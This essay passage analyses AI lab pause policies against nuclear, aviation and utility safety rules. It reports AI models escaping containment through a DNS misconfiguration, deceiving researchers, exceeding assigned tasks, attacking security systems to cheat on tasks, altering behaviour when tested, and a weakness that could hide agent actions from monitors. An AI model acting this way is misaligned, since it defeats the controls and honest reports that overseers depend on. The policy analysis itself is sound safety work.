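On August 18, OpenAI announced a wider, two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It said that the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra had together made this work more urgent. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, and on September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experiments. Work on products for customers continued. OpenAI did not quantify the "great cost and delays" of its security work. It gave a figure only for its new monitoring, which takes computing equal to roughly 20%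 of what the monitored models use and continues after the pause ends.

On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access during a training run that was supposed to have none. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

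Press reports at the time gave a later start date for the pause. On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that OpenAI decided to halt training hours after that disclosure. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traced the pause to the training run instead, and reported that OpenAI's mechanism for stopping the model had failed. On October 23, OpenAI said it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

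Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). They gave no figure, and they had some reason to stress the disadvantage of pausing alone, because they were asking other labs to accept shared limits at the time.

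On **September 28**, while that pause was still running, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. This was a cancellation of one model, so it has no length. OpenAI stated no cost. But Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so the company probably gave up something valuable.

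### Most of the pauses followed an incident

Most of these stops came after something had gone wrong. Incidents led to the July and September pauses and were part of the reason for the two-week stop in August. Only the Astra restrictions of August 7 and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra resulted mainly from testing.

OpenAI mostly stopped after something had gone wrong, which is closer to repairing a breakdown than to scheduled maintenance. A lab needs little persuading to stop when its models have just broken into another company. The record is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI responds to a scare than of whether it would stop on schedule when nothing has gone wrong.

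The shelved model is probably the best evidence that testing can stop a launch, since OpenAI dropped it weeks before its planned release. But OpenAI was already in the middle of a pause that month, lawmakers were pressing AI labs to slow down, and the company had a strong new model on sale, GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier in September.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for IPOs that summer, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a pause. A lab can also have commercial reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued to Axios that without a pause OpenAI would have lost even more researchers. This resembles Hausman's explanation that the nuclear plants' owners looked after their reactors partly because neglect could lead to a shutdown. It also suggests that the incentive works only when staff, customers or officials can see the problem.

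Counting pauses cannot show how often labs pause when they should. A company may announce that it has stopped a training run, but it has little reason to announce that it considered stopping one and carried on.

### Anthropic's reason for not pausing

On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards set out in a 186-page report. According to Axios, the company said these safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

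The logic is sound if Anthropic's safeguards were as good as it believed, because pausing would then have cost money and achieved little. A capability threshold is supposed to stop work only when safeguards are not ready, so a lab with working safeguards has no reason to pause just because another lab's have failed.

The argument depends on a judgement by the company that stands to lose from the pause. Transocean, too, had a reasoned case for not taking its blowout preventer apart. Anthropic also had some evidence against its own judgement, because its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. The August report could still have been right, since the company may have fixed the problem by then. But readers needed more than the company's confidence, preferably a check by someone with nothing to gain from the answer.

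Anthropic did put its reasons in writing before continuing, which most managers don't do when they postpone an overhaul. Under a default pause, a named executive would have to sign a document like this before development could continue. Without that rule, the company could have continued whether or not it wrote the document.

### Failure rates that nobody knows

An airline can set a greasing interval by measuring wear on many similar aircraft, though Alaska Airlines did not do this properly. An AI lab has no fleet of identical models, and each new model may be able to do things the last one could not. OpenAI gave this as a reason why it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

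Suppose a lab has completed 20 large training runs without serious harm, and each run carried the same risk, *p*. The chance of no serious harm in all 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the lab cannot use this record to rule out a risk of nearly one in seven on the next run. For an aircraft part that had lasted 100,000 flights without failing, the same calculation would put the limit at about 0.003% per flight. Assuming equal risk also favors the lab, because the next model will probably be more capable than the previous 20.

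A lab therefore can't calculate how long it may safely delay a pause, whereas a good maintenance engineer sometimes can. The warning from the five-day overhaul, that a spell without accidents is poor evidence of safety, applies even more strongly to a lab because it has fewer trials to learn from. Smaller incidents can provide some of the missing evidence. Condon noted that by late September OpenAI had shared six other reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and introduced a framework for tracking such cases.

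The danger also builds up differently. Unlike pumps, a model's weights don't wear out with use. The risk grows mainly when a lab makes its models more capable, or gives them more access, without strengthening the safeguards. Deferring a test is still dangerous for a lab, but the number of months since the last test is a poor measure of the danger. A lab that has made no progress for half a year may need a new test less than one that has made a big advance in three weeks.

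### Repairs that may not exist

Some AI safeguards are like replacing a worn jackscrew nut, where the mechanic knows what a good nut looks like and how to fit it. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every run in which models used tools. The company knew what to do, and within weeks it had extended the monitoring and begun moving work to more isolated systems. Labs can list such jobs, set deadlines and track the backlog almost exactly as an oil company would.

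Alignment is different, because there is no established method for making a deceptive model honest. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra instead of announcing a later date for it. A lab that pauses to fix a problem like this is doing research, which may fail. The lab may also think it has succeeded when the model has only become better at passing the test.

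That weakens one of the main arguments for maintenance. The BP refinery at Lima could accept six months of higher costs because its managers had good reason to expect fewer breakdowns afterwards. A lab can't promise its investors that three months of alignment work will pay for itself. But Repenning and Sterman's advice to protect prevention from the demands of production still makes sense, perhaps even more so here, because work with uncertain results is the easiest to cut. And even if a pause fixes nothing, it keeps a model that may be dangerous away from customers, much as a plant can keep a faulty unit shut while engineers look for the fault.

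### Pauses with no end date

The manager of the invented plant could estimate the overhaul's cost by multiplying five days by $1 million. Real overhauls do overrun, often because crews open up equipment and find unexpected damage. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition is sensible, but it doesn't give a finance director a date to plan around.

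Uncertainty about how long a pause will last makes it more expensive than it looks. Suppose a pause costs a lab $10 million a day, and the work that must be done before restarting has an 80% chance of taking 10 days and a 20% chance of taking 100. The most likely cost is $100 million, but the average is $280 million, for 28 days. Executives who see the average will be more reluctant to start a pause. Those who planned for 10 days will be tempted to declare the work finished on day eleven, and without an agreed test for completion, it may be hard to prove them wrong.

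At Texas City, supervisors skipped checks of critical alarms because the unit was about to restart after a planned shutdown. Pressure to resume can therefore undo safety work even when everyone knows what the work is and when it should end. If a pause has no fixed end, a lab probably has to protect the decision to restart at least as carefully as the decision to stop.

### What rivals gain from a pause

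When a refinery shuts for five days, its competitors sell a little more fuel, but they don't become permanently better at refining oil, and the refinery sells the same product when it reopens. A lab's rivals may gain more from a pause. A customer who switches to a better model may build products around it and stay, and a rival that uses its own models for research may increase its lead. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

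In another respect, a lab is better off than a refinery, because it can keep selling its current model while it pauses the next one, whereas a refinery that has shut produces nothing. OpenAI did this in August, and the slowdown seems to have done little immediate harm to demand. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11, Astra was on the market and using so much computing capacity that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier. This can't show how many customers OpenAI would have had without the delay, or what its rivals did with the time.

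The comparison with maintenance seems fairly good for a pause of a few weeks, when a lab loses some time but keeps most of its business. The comparison gets worse as the pause lengthens. A lab that stopped for a year while others continued would be more like a refinery leaving the market. Lessons about hidden risk and who should approve a restart still apply to a long pause, but a lab's self-interest is much less likely to sustain it.

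Refineries also have some protection because their competitors need to shut for overhauls too, often under the same safety rules, so each gains a little when another shuts. Nothing comparable requires AI labs to take turns pausing. When OpenAI paused in August, federal review of new American models was voluntary, and Anthropic was free to decide it did not need to stop.

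## Deciding what starts a pause and what ends it

A pause rule depends heavily on its trigger, the condition that starts the pause. OpenAI restricted work on Astra on August 7, 2026, before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical threshold, and announced its conclusion 25 days later. If a rule had required proof first, the restricted work could have continued for most of August.

A lab can pause on a set date, when a model reaches a set score, or when the lab can't rule out that the model is dangerous. Staff under pressure can find ways around any of these triggers, and all of them will sometimes stop safe work.

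### Stopping on a date

A date is the simplest trigger. For example, the lab could stop at the start of each quarter and run its tests before going on. The head of testing then doesn't have to convince anyone that the model is dangerous to get a pause.

Companies usually get around a deadline by moving it. Alaska Airlines kept lengthening the interval between greasings, so its records showed none overdue. Anthropic could do the same with its risk reports, because it sets their deadline itself, but it couldn't change a deadline set by law. GovAI mentions that SB 53, a Californian AI law, requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, although reporting doesn't pause development. A lab can also meet a deadline but plan around it, by starting its biggest training run just after the tests.

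Most scheduled stops will reveal no problems, but these false alarms are fairly cheap because the lab can have its tests ready and find other work for its chips. At $10 million a day, four three-day stops a year would cost at most $120 million.

The bigger weakness is that a model can change a great deal between two dates. OpenAI's stage reviews avoid this, because they come when a model moves from research to internal use, or from there to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November safety document, explains that once staff can use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. So before allowing internal use, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how the model tends to behave.

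A review like this happens when the danger increases, rather than on a fixed schedule. The obvious way to avoid it is to keep a model officially in research while more and more people use it.

### Stopping at a score

With a measured threshold, work stops when a model scores above a mark the lab chose in advance, such as 80% on a set of hacking tasks. Work on models plainly too weak to be dangerous continues without interruption. If the lab publishes the mark and the score, outsiders can check whether it followed its rule.

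The people who run a test can strongly influence the score. A model with poor tools, little time or clumsy instructions will do worse than it could. Staff can also repeat a test after a bad result and keep the result they prefer, much as Alaska Airlines' staff measured the worn nut again and got a lower figure. The model may also distort the score if it detects the test and changes its behaviour. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on OpenAI's September training guidelines, says the company wants its teams to track whether this happens.

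Scores can also be misleadingly high. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

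The first score turned out to be an accurate warning. But if Astra had only memorised the answers, a rule to stop at 90% would have made OpenAI pause unnecessarily. A perfect score also means the test can't measure how much more dangerous the next model is.

Many thresholds don't include a number. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires a model to attack "many" hardened systems, so somebody has to decide what counts as many.

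### Stopping when danger can't be ruled out

A lab can pause by default and continue only if it has good evidence that the model is below the threshold, so that nobody gains by testing slowly or badly.

OpenAI uses a small version of this rule in its training runs. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. 日本時事新聞 reports that when a research model got limited internet access on September 20, the monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The stopping mechanism had reportedly failed, which may explain much of the delay.

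The easiest way to game this trigger is to lower the standard for ruling out danger. A lab that used to ask for experiments might start to accept a short memo from an expert. This is harder to spot than a changed date, because the wording of the policy stays the same.

This trigger will probably cause the most false alarms, and they will become more common as models approach a threshold. If the trigger stops every new model, executives may get used to signing overrides. How much a false alarm disrupts a lab depends on how well the lab has prepared. A lab with stronger safeguards ready can switch them on and continue, while one that hasn't built them has to stop for the whole pause.

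It seems best to combine the triggers. A test score well above the threshold can stop work without further discussion, and an ambiguous score can stop it until the lab rules out danger. A set date or a move to a new stage can start a pause even if nobody has run the tests.

### The incentive not to declare

If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold leads to an expensive stop, staff have a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for replacing its old policy. As GovAI explains, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. That could have misled the public about the risk.

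This can happen without anyone lying, because results near a threshold are usually open to interpretation. A team that knows a declaration will leave the company's chips idle is likely to question a high score more closely than a low one. Nuclear operators have a similar incentive to judge a doubtful pump operable, because declaring a required safety system inoperable starts a countdown that can end in a shutdown.

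Anthropic dealt with the problem by dropping its commitment to pause. Under its current policy, it can publish a report that calls the industry's risk unacceptably high and still continue development. GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, thought this was more honest than keeping a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. But they expected such a report to provoke a much weaker reaction than a pause would.

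Removing the stop makes it easier for a lab to be candid about crossing a threshold, but it also removes the main reason for having the threshold. A lab could instead keep the stop and make declaring a crossing less disruptive, mainly by preparing the safeguards early. It could also take the decision away from people whose launch depends on the answer.

### Two declarations made before the evidence was complete

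On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included tighter security for the model's weights and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that a model had reached its threshold for such weapons, as it had with previous models. It had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it called the step precautionary and provisional. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older standard.

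This declaration does not appear to have stopped anything. The safeguards were ready, partly because Anthropic had adopted a narrower security rule eight days earlier, so the company could make the declaration and launch on the same day.

OpenAI's declaration about Astra was more disruptive. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High threshold for hacking, and some of its research systems did not yet meet the security requirements it now considered necessary. OpenAI based the declaration on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It then paused the Astra work that did not meet the security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

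Later tests confirmed the concern, so OpenAI had gained 25 days of tighter control over a model that needed it. If the tests had shown that Astra was only at High, OpenAI would have lost some research time but kept security improvements it would probably have needed for the next model anyway.

In both cases, a company acted because it could not rule out danger. This is encouraging, but a lab that decided not to act would have had nothing to announce.

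The cases also suggest that developers find it easier to declare that a model has reached a threshold when they have prepared safeguards in advance. OpenAI took this approach in June 2025, when it described the safeguards it was strengthening as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

### How likely does danger have to be?

A lab can choose its trigger more sensibly if it knows roughly how much risk justifies a pause. Let *p* be the chance that going on leads to a disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the loss from pausing. If the pause removes the risk, it is justified when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

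Suppose a 20-day pause costs $10 million a day, or $200 million in total, and the disaster would cost $50 billion. The break-even chance of disaster is $200 million divided by $50 billion, or 0.4%. A lab that pauses only when a model is more likely than not to cause the disaster is using a threshold more than a hundred times too high.

Now suppose that, before testing its model, the lab thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it would cause the $50 billion loss if the lab went on. The lab's test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

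Out of 1,000 models like this, 20 would be dangerous and 980 safe. The test would flag 18 of the dangerous ones and 98 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has an 18 in 116, or 15.5%, chance of being dangerous. It would pass the other 884, 2 of them dangerous, so a model that passes has a 0.23% chance of being dangerous. The lab should pause if the test flags the model and can go on if the model passes.

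About five in six of these alarms would be false, which would make the test unpopular. But pausing all 116 flagged models would cost $23.2 billion, and the 18 disasters would have cost $900 billion.

If the chance of danger before the test is instead 4%, the lab should pause whatever the test shows. Even a pass would leave a 0.46% chance of danger, which is above break-even.

| Chance of danger before the test | After an alarm | After a pass | What the lab should do |
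|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.27% | 0.003% | Go on either way |
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.23% | Pause only after an alarm |
| 4% | 27.3% | 0.46% | Pause either way |

With these figures, the test result affects the decision only if the starting chance is between about 0.045% and 3.5%. Above that range, the lab needs a better test or stronger safeguards before it can go on.

The starting chance is largely a guess. An executive who wants to launch can argue for 2% when a colleague thinks it is 4%, and neither can prove the other wrong. The lab should at least make its estimate before anyone sees the test results, so that nobody can choose the number that permits the launch.

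The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much harm gaming the test can do. Suppose staff start from a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, but run the test up to three times and accept the first pass. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model's chance of getting through rises from 10% to about 27%, and a model that passes has a 0.55% chance of being dangerous. The lab would go on when it should have paused. If the testers run the test only once but give the model such poor tools that they catch just 60% of dangerous models, the chance of danger after a pass is 0.9%.

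The assumption that a pause removes all the risk is optimistic, especially if the problem is alignment and nobody is sure how to fix it. If the pause removed only half the risk, the break-even chance would double to 0.8%, and if it removed a tenth, it would be 4%. The case for pausing after an alarm is still fairly robust, because at a 15.5% chance, a $200 million pause is worthwhile if it removes more than about 2.6% of the risk.

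A rule meant to protect the public has to use the full $50 billion loss for *L*. A lab, like the $500 million firm with the overdue overhaul, may count only its own losses. If it expected to pay a tenth of the total, it would set *L* at $5 billion and get a break-even chance of 4%. With a 2% starting chance, it would see no need to pause even without a test.

### Why a restart needs more evidence

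Suppose the test raises an alarm, the lab pauses, and the model then passes a second test that is just as accurate and independent of the first. The pass only cancels out the alarm, so the chance of danger falls from 15.5% back to 2%, which is still five times the break-even figure. One pass would have been enough to let the model continue if the first test hadn't raised an alarm, but now the lab needs another independent pass to bring the chance down to 0.23%.

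*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, with a higher bar for restarting than for stopping. The gap between the two bars also has a practical benefit, because without it, small random changes in a model's score near the stopping mark might stop and restart work repeatedly.

If the lab repairs a model by training it on tasks like those in the test it failed, a later pass may show only that the model has learned to handle those tasks. At least some of the tests for ending the pause should therefore be new to the people who made the repair.

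Before any pause begins, the lab should write down what evidence it will require to restart. People can then argue about that standard without knowing which model or launch date is at stake. During a pause, executives can easily persuade themselves that the evidence they already have is enough. If the standard turns out to be unreasonable, the lab can record an override and explain why.

### What Californian utilities do before restoring power

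California's electricity companies face a similar decision when they cut power to prevent wildfires. Strong, dry winds can bring down a live line or blow a branch onto it, so the companies switch off lines in threatened areas when the forecast is bad enough. These shutoffs are hard on customers, particularly people who rely on medical equipment at home, and the companies are under strong pressure to end them quickly.

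When the wind that caused the shutoff drops, the companies don't immediately switch the lines back on. Crews first patrol the lines by truck, on foot or by helicopter. They look for damage the wind did while the power was off and repair it. Some of this work needs daylight, so customers can spend another night without power after the weather has cleared.

A lab that closes the gap a model escaped through is in a similar position, because there may be other gaps. The lab's inspection is also harder than the utility's. A utility has a map of its lines and crews who know what a broken one looks like, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a capable model could get out of a computer network.

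### What OpenAI required before it resumed

OpenAI's restart on October 1 included an inspection of this kind. The September 20 escape used a misconfigured DNS server, part of the system that turns web names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and Reuters reports that they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use.

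If OpenAI had fixed only the DNS problem, it might have restarted training with those other flaws still in place. But nobody outside the company could have known beforehand what it would take to restart. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted the company's promise to wait until it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition depended on the company's own confidence, so the people who wanted to resume could have met it by becoming confident themselves.

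OpenAI also did this inspection itself. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

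The August restarts had clearer conditions, at least for security. OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model. It also aimed to arrange its networks so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. Much of the paused work stayed on hold until staff moved it to systems that met the new standard. An engineer can check most of these requirements fairly directly.

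OpenAI was more cautious with its largest training run. It first did smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This is sensible because a small run that goes wrong will probably do less damage. OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, but did not say how much.

### How little the policies say about what is adequate

Labs have put far more effort into defining dangerous abilities than into defining adequate safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but its framework gives no figure for what is sufficient. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an earlier restart. It had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got round its restrictions. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed a small set of past incidents with new safeguards in place. It reported that the safeguards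 caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity, but it published no pass mark.

On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra to be Critical and, in the same post, declared its safeguards good enough for release. The model went on sale two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Test results supported the decision. When given prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

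These are big improvements, and OpenAI had other filters to catch requests that Astra didn't refuse. But a reader can't tell whether a result of 85% instead of 91.5% would have delayed the launch. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain said had missed "an extremely high bar". The bar can evidently stop a launch, but outsiders still don't know where it is.

Anthropic's policies have a similar gap. In the old one, Anthropic promised to keep risk at "acceptable levels", and the new one calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. GovAI points out that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 safeguards, which were meant for more dangerous models.

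Security against theft is a partial exception, because an outside expert could at least test a lab against a published description. Level 4 on the security scale published by RAND, a research organisation, is meant to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic now lists Level 4 only among its recommendations for the whole industry.

Some vagueness is hard to avoid. Nobody knows exactly which safeguards will be enough for a model that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic considered it "overly rigid" to specify them so far ahead. A lab could still commit to the kind and amount of evidence it will require. After an escape like the one in September, for example, it might restart only when:

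- engineers have reproduced the escape and blocked it in two independent ways;
- attackers at least as capable as the paused model have made 300 varied attempts to get out, without success;
- the monitoring has caught every replay of the original incident;
- a small training run has finished without a serious alert.

If the attempts are independent and typical of what the model might try, 300 failures without a success give 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 100 would succeed. That rate may still be too high for a model that makes thousands of attempts, and the lab would have to defend the number it chose. But once the lab had set the number at 300, an executive who wanted to restart after 120 attempts would need to sign an override.

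## Making work stop unless someone authorises it to go on

Even a well-chosen trigger does little if work continues until somebody stops it. Nuclear plants and airlines avoid this problem by giving staff a limited time to repair a fault. If the fault isn't repaired in time, the reactor must shut down or the aircraft must stay on the ground, even if nobody has shown that the fault is dangerous.

### The repair clock at a nuclear plant

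An American power reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set the limits within which it may run. Some of these, called limiting conditions for operation, set the minimum level of working equipment that the plant needs to operate safely. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Technical specifications*, an operator that doesn't meet one of these conditions must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications permit. The remedy usually has a deadline, called a completion time.

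Suppose a reactor has two containment spray trains, separate sets of pumps and pipes that would spray water inside the reactor building after an accident to lower the pressure. The plant makes just as much electricity when both are broken, so this is the kind of equipment managers tend to neglect. At 9 am on a Monday, staff discover that one train doesn't work. If the completion time is 72 hours, they have until 9 am on Thursday to repair it. If it still doesn't work by then, they have to shut down the reactor.

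If both trains are broken, the staff get no repair time. A catch-all rule called LCO 3.0.3 applies, as it does whenever a plant has missed a repair deadline and has no other instructions, or is in a situation that the specifications don't cover. Mann (2021), in *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback*, an industry proposal to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out the rule's clock. For a fault discovered at 9 am on Monday, it would run like this:

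- by 10 am, the operators have started the process of shutting down;
- by 4 pm, the nuclear chain reaction has stopped, although the reactor is still hot;
- by 10 pm, the reactor is partly cooled;
- by 10 pm on Tuesday, it is in cold shutdown.

The operators can call off the shutdown if they repair the equipment in time. But nobody has to persuade the plant manager that an accident is likely, and the manager can't keep the reactor running by asking for more evidence.

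A stricter rule covers safety limits, such as the maximum pressure in the reactor. If a plant exceeds one, it must shut down and may not restart until the NRC authorises it. The plant also needs automatic devices set to act before it reaches the limit, so the most urgent stops don't depend on anyone keeping track of a deadline.

### How often the clock runs out

Mann counted 52 immediate shutdowns that the specifications required between 2010 and 2020, over about 1,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one per reactor every 19 years. Operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under the catch-all rule.

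Mann's proposal treats this as a sign that operators need more time, since they could often have fixed the problem without starting a shutdown. It may equally be a sign that the rule works, because a crew that must begin shutting down within an hour has a strong reason to find the missing part. The figures can't show how quickly the same crews would have made the repairs if they had been given a day.

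The proposal would have extended the first hour to 24 if the problem was unplanned and the operators assessed and managed the risk. The industry reasonably argued that most of the equipment covered by these rules is on standby, so a fault in it doesn't disturb a reactor that is running steadily. A rapid shutdown, however, exercises much of the plant and gives a hurried crew more chances to make mistakes. The NRC accepts in its own guidance that moving between full power and cold shutdown can be riskier than staying in either state.

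This argument is much weaker for a training run, because a lab can save a copy of the model and stop without straining anything. It is stronger for a model already on sale, because hospitals or security teams may depend on the model and turning it off suddenly could do harm. A lab might therefore need a slower procedure for withdrawing it.

Nuclear deadlines have also become longer. Under wording in a 1980 NRC letter, operators had one hour to reach hot standby. They now have seven, although the deadline for cold shutdown is still 37 hours. The NRC later prepared a model application that would let plants of one design take seven days, instead of 72 hours, to repair a single spray train. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training document, describes a programme that lets plants calculate longer completion times, up to 30 days, from their own estimates of risk.

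Alaska Airlines lengthened its greasing intervals in much the same way. The nuclear extensions look better justified, because plants have to support them with a risk analysis and can't exceed the 30-day limit whatever the result. However, the FAA accepted Alaska's intervals too, so a regulator's approval is reliable only if the analysis behind it is sound.

Plants also get a grace period for late equipment tests, which the NRC manual says is "not meant for operational convenience". A plant that needs to run past a repair deadline has to ask the NRC for relief in that particular case, and it would struggle to get an answer within the catch-all rule's first hour.

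### The airline's list of permitted faults

An airliner has so many parts that some of them are often broken. American rules ground an aircraft with broken equipment unless its minimum equipment list allows it to fly. The FAA approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own, which can be stricter but not looser. The lists leave out parts that must always work, such as wings and rudders.

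When a pilot reports a fault, a mechanic checks whether the list covers the faulty equipment. If it doesn't, and the aircraft needs that equipment to fly safely, the airline has to repair it before take-off. If it does, the aircraft can go, usually under certain conditions. For example, an aircraft can typically fly for a few days with a broken flight data recorder only if its cockpit voice recorder works. This procedure reduces the problem that Rasmussen saw in layered defences.

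Each listed fault also has a repair deadline.

| Category | Time allowed for the repair | Can a US airline extend it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | No |
| B | 3 days | Yes, if the FAA has authorised it to grant extensions |
| C | 10 days | Yes, on the same terms |
| D | 120 days | No |

The repair period starts at the midnight after a fault is logged, so an airline has until the end of Thursday to fix a Category B fault logged on Monday morning. If the airline extends the deadline, it has to tell the FAA within 24 hours. European rules allow one extension, no longer than the original repair period, and only if events outside the airline's control prevented the repair.

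Neither the FAA nor its European counterpart appears to publish how often airlines use these extensions, so it is hard to say how firm the deadlines are in practice. An airline could be within the rules whether it extends two repairs a year or two a week.

The most useful part of this system for a lab is probably how it handles faults nobody foresaw. If something important breaks and isn't on the list, the aircraft doesn't fly. If a lab's rule listed only the faults that stop work, work would continue after a new kind of fault.

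A list of permitted faults can also give false comfort. On August 20, 2008, the crew of Spanair Flight 5022 returned from the runway at Madrid because a temperature probe was overheating. A mechanic disconnected the probe's heater, and the airline's list allowed the aircraft to leave without it. The crew then tried to take off without extending the flaps. The alarm that should have warned them did not sound, and 154 people died. Spanish investigators thought one faulty relay might have caused both the overheating and the alarm failure, though they couldn't establish this. If they were right, the fault that the list permitted was a symptom of a much more serious one.

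### Davis-Besse, where the reactor kept running

In 2001, inspectors found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of some American reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most likely to have the same problem to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which operated the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it shut the reactor for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

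NRC staff prepared an order that would have shut the plant by December 31. After FirstEnergy objected, the agency accepted a compromise date of February 16, which let the plant run for 47 more days.

In March 2002, the inspection led workers to discover damage worse than cracks. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid, which was more than six inches thick. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the coolant, and it was not designed to do so.

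The NRC's independent Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the agency had accepted the later date in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The Inspector General also concluded that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonably high burden of proof, requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe should have been enough. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the finding about cost and defended the staff's judgement of the risk.

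Davis-Besse already had a default-off rule that should have applied. Reactor specifications generally forbid any leak through the metal that contains the coolant, and give operators only hours to begin a shutdown if they find one. But the time limit starts only when somebody finds the leak, and nobody could inspect the nozzles properly while the reactor was running. Because the plant hadn't done the inspection that might have forced a shutdown, it could keep running.

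The NRC could then stop the plant only by issuing an order. It was in the same position as the head of testing at a lab where launches go ahead unless someone objects. Its evidence was incomplete, and the company could argue that a shutdown was certain to cost money.

The 47-day delay exposed the public to a risk that neither the company nor the regulator had measured. No accident happened, and the delay probably did little to enlarge a hole that had been growing for years. An inspection in December would almost certainly have found the same damage and led to a similar closure. The plant stayed shut for about two years, at a cost of around $600 million. FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the state of the lid, so the regulator was also working with bad information.

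A better rule would have allowed the reactor to run only if its lid had been inspected recently. FirstEnergy could still have asked for more time, but the reactor would have shut down if the NRC had not replied.

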